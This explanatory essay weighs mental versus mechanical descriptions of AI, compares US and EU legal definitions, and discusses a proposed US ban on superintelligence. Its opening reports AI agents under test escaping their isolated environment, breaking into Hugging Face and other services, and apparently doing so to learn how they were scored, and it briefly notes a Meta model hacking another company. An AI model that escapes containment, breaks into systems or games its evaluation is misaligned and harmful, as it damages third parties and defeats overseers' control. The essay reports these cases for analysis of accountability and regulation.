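In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In August, a brief independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

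A writer could describe the incident in mental terms. In that description, the agents wanted to know how OpenAI was scoring them and realized they might find out by leaving the enclosure, so they escaped, exchanged messages, and broke into another company's computers together.

The same writer could describe the break-in in mechanical words. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on a test of hacking ability, and the restrictions on them had gaps. Training had made the models more likely to produce outputs that earn high scores. The surrounding software carried out commands in those outputs, and some of the commands opened Hugging Face's systems. Text from one agent became input for others, and about 700 agents produced commands that contributed to the break-in.

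The intrusion at Hugging Face was the same whether the agents are described as wanting something or in mechanical terms, but a security engineer may make different predictions from the two descriptions. If she thinks the agents wanted something, she will expect them to look for a second gap once she closes the first. She could also reach that prediction from the mechanical description, by noticing that training favours any output that works, but it would take her longer.

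Words for feelings are much less useful to her. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in a widely read account that the agents "became giddy with excitement" and that many of them died. *Why AI Isn't Conscious* reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading" and denied that the agents felt, wanted or experienced anything. Seth also insisted that AI companies must "massively improve" how they test and contain their software. Fernando (2026), in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, also thinks AI can be dangerous without having a mind. He warns against treating a model's internal representation of fear as real fear, but he also warns that models can deceive people and copy themselves.

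Describing AI in mental terms could still change whom the public blames. Bender and Inie (2026) argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that treating a system as an independent agent obscures the people who build and use it. The Contrarian calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", a phrase it takes from the writer Dan Davies, because people can shift blame to it until nobody is held accountable.

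*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes a case in which reporters mistook a chatbot's output for a company statement. After people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of women and girls, *Newsweek* reported that Grok had apologized, and CNBC reported that it was fixing the lapses. xAI had announced neither an apology nor a fix. A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology". When asked for comment, xAI had sent only its stock reply, "legacy media lies".

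Mechanical words can hide people's role just as well. MeriTalk describes a separate incident in which one of Meta's models hacked another company after "a testing misconfiguration" gave it access to the internet. That phrase doesn't imply that the model had a motive, but it also leaves out whoever configured the test.

Under current law, neither description moves responsibility from the company to the software, which cannot pay damages or go to prison. Similarly, the owner of a dog that steals food must pay for it even if the dog wanted the food, and may be in a worse position if they knew that the dog steals. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours looking for defects in the product, and a court could examine OpenAI's restrictions in this way without deciding whether the agents wanted anything. Fernando fears that companies will one day claim their systems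 are conscious to shield themselves from liability. This would work only if courts or legislatures accepted that the system, and not the company, should answer for the harm.

### What the laws define

Legal definitions of AI also do not address whether a system understands. The table compares the definitions in US federal law and the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

| | United States, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | European Union, AI Act, Article 3(1) |
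|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A machine-based system | A machine-based system designed to work with some degree of autonomy |
| Objectives | People define them | They may be explicit or implicit |
| Use of inputs | It perceives environments, builds models from what it perceives, and uses these to formulate options | It infers from its inputs how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
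| Change after release | Not mentioned | Possible but not required |

"Perceives" and "infers" usually describe what minds do, but these definitions use them in a less demanding sense. Under the American definition, a camera system that detects pedestrians perceives its environment, whether or not it knows what a pedestrian is. The EU's legislators used "infers" mainly to separate AI from simpler software, and an explanatory passage in the Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A regulator can apply either definition without taking a position on the Chinese room argument.

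An earlier American definition, in the defence authorization act for 2019, came closer to the dispute over the meaning of intelligence. It included systems designed "to think or act like a human" and systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning". Because of the word "or", a system designed only to act like a human still qualified.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which he later revised, argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to decide what a regulation covers. He tested existing definitions against six requirements and found that they clearly met only one, flexibility. He thought it debatable whether they were easy to understand and apply. They failed the other three:

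- They cover too much. A program that plays games can achieve goals, but nobody needs to regulate it.
- They also leave things out. If AI has to achieve its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians does not count, although it is the one that most needs regulating.
- They are vague. Some compare machines with human intelligence, which nobody has defined to general satisfaction, and others replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is no easier to define.

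The self-driving car example shows that defining intelligence by performance can be a poor basis for safety law, whatever its merits in philosophy. Neither definition in the table has that fault, because both cover systems that make predictions, even bad ones.

Schuett proposes that lawmakers start with the risks they want to reduce and name what causes them. The cause could be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), an application such as face recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world. A rule prompted by the Hugging Face incident might cover any system that can break into computers, whatever its maker calls it.

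Despite its name, the EU's AI Act partly does what Schuett wants. It uses "AI system" to define its scope, but bans only a few uses and places heavy duties on some others, such as choosing whom to hire. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A spam filter can count as an AI system and still face almost no requirements. Schuett's objection therefore applies more strongly to a law that treats everything called AI alike. His own approach works less well for general-purpose models, because a list of applications is of little use when one model can do most of them. Capabilities are a better basis for regulating these models, though this requires ongoing testing.

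### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill, co-sponsored by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, that uses "superintelligence" in nearly Bostrom's sense (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. The Associated Press reported that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

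Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their statement introducing the bill on 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains". Under the first wording, a prosecutor could have cited Chen and colleagues' article as evidence that the best language models were already illegal.

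The second wording is narrower but still vague in the way Schuett describes, because it does not specify which humans to compare with or how to count domains. An alternative test in the bill avoids the comparison by covering any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These tests are much closer to what Schuett recommends.

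If a law on AI used the word "deceive", the old argument over whether mental terms apply to machines could end up in court. A company might claim that its model cannot deceive anyone, because deceiving requires beliefs and a model has none. Lawmakers could prevent this by defining deception by its effects, for example as producing false statements that lead people to act against their interests.

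Lawmakers elsewhere have used the word in a similar sense. The campaign group ControlAI drafted a British bill against "artificial superintelligence systems", which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a 2025 US Senate bill that would have officials assess the risk of systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains.

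Trump's renaming complicated this usage. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", in Roll Call's spelling. Casar complained that experts were warning about superintelligence while Trump wanted to encourage it. They may not have meant the same thing by the word. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026), citing *Axios*, reports that it was unclear whether Trump intended the established meaning. But by Chalmers's test the quarrel is not only about a word, because without "superintelligence" Sanders and Casar still want to pause the development of advanced AI and Trump still wants to speed it up.

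The clash makes official language harder to follow. An official who applied Trump's order to a memo on the bill might describe a proposed Department of Super Intelligence whose duties include preventing superintelligence. A court would probably not be confused, because it would use the definition in the statute. Campaigners have a harder task, because a warning about superintelligence sounds foolish to people who have learned that the word includes software for scheduling repairs.

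The new name could affect regulation more if Congress also changed the legal definition. Other laws can refer to that definition instead of writing their own, and a draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office that covers chatbots, training data and the government's own use of AI does this. If Congress adopted a new definition from Kratsios that covered only the most capable systems, laws that refer to the old one would cover less. They might then no longer apply to an older program that wrongly rejects people for jobs or benefits, even though it would be no less likely to make mistakes.
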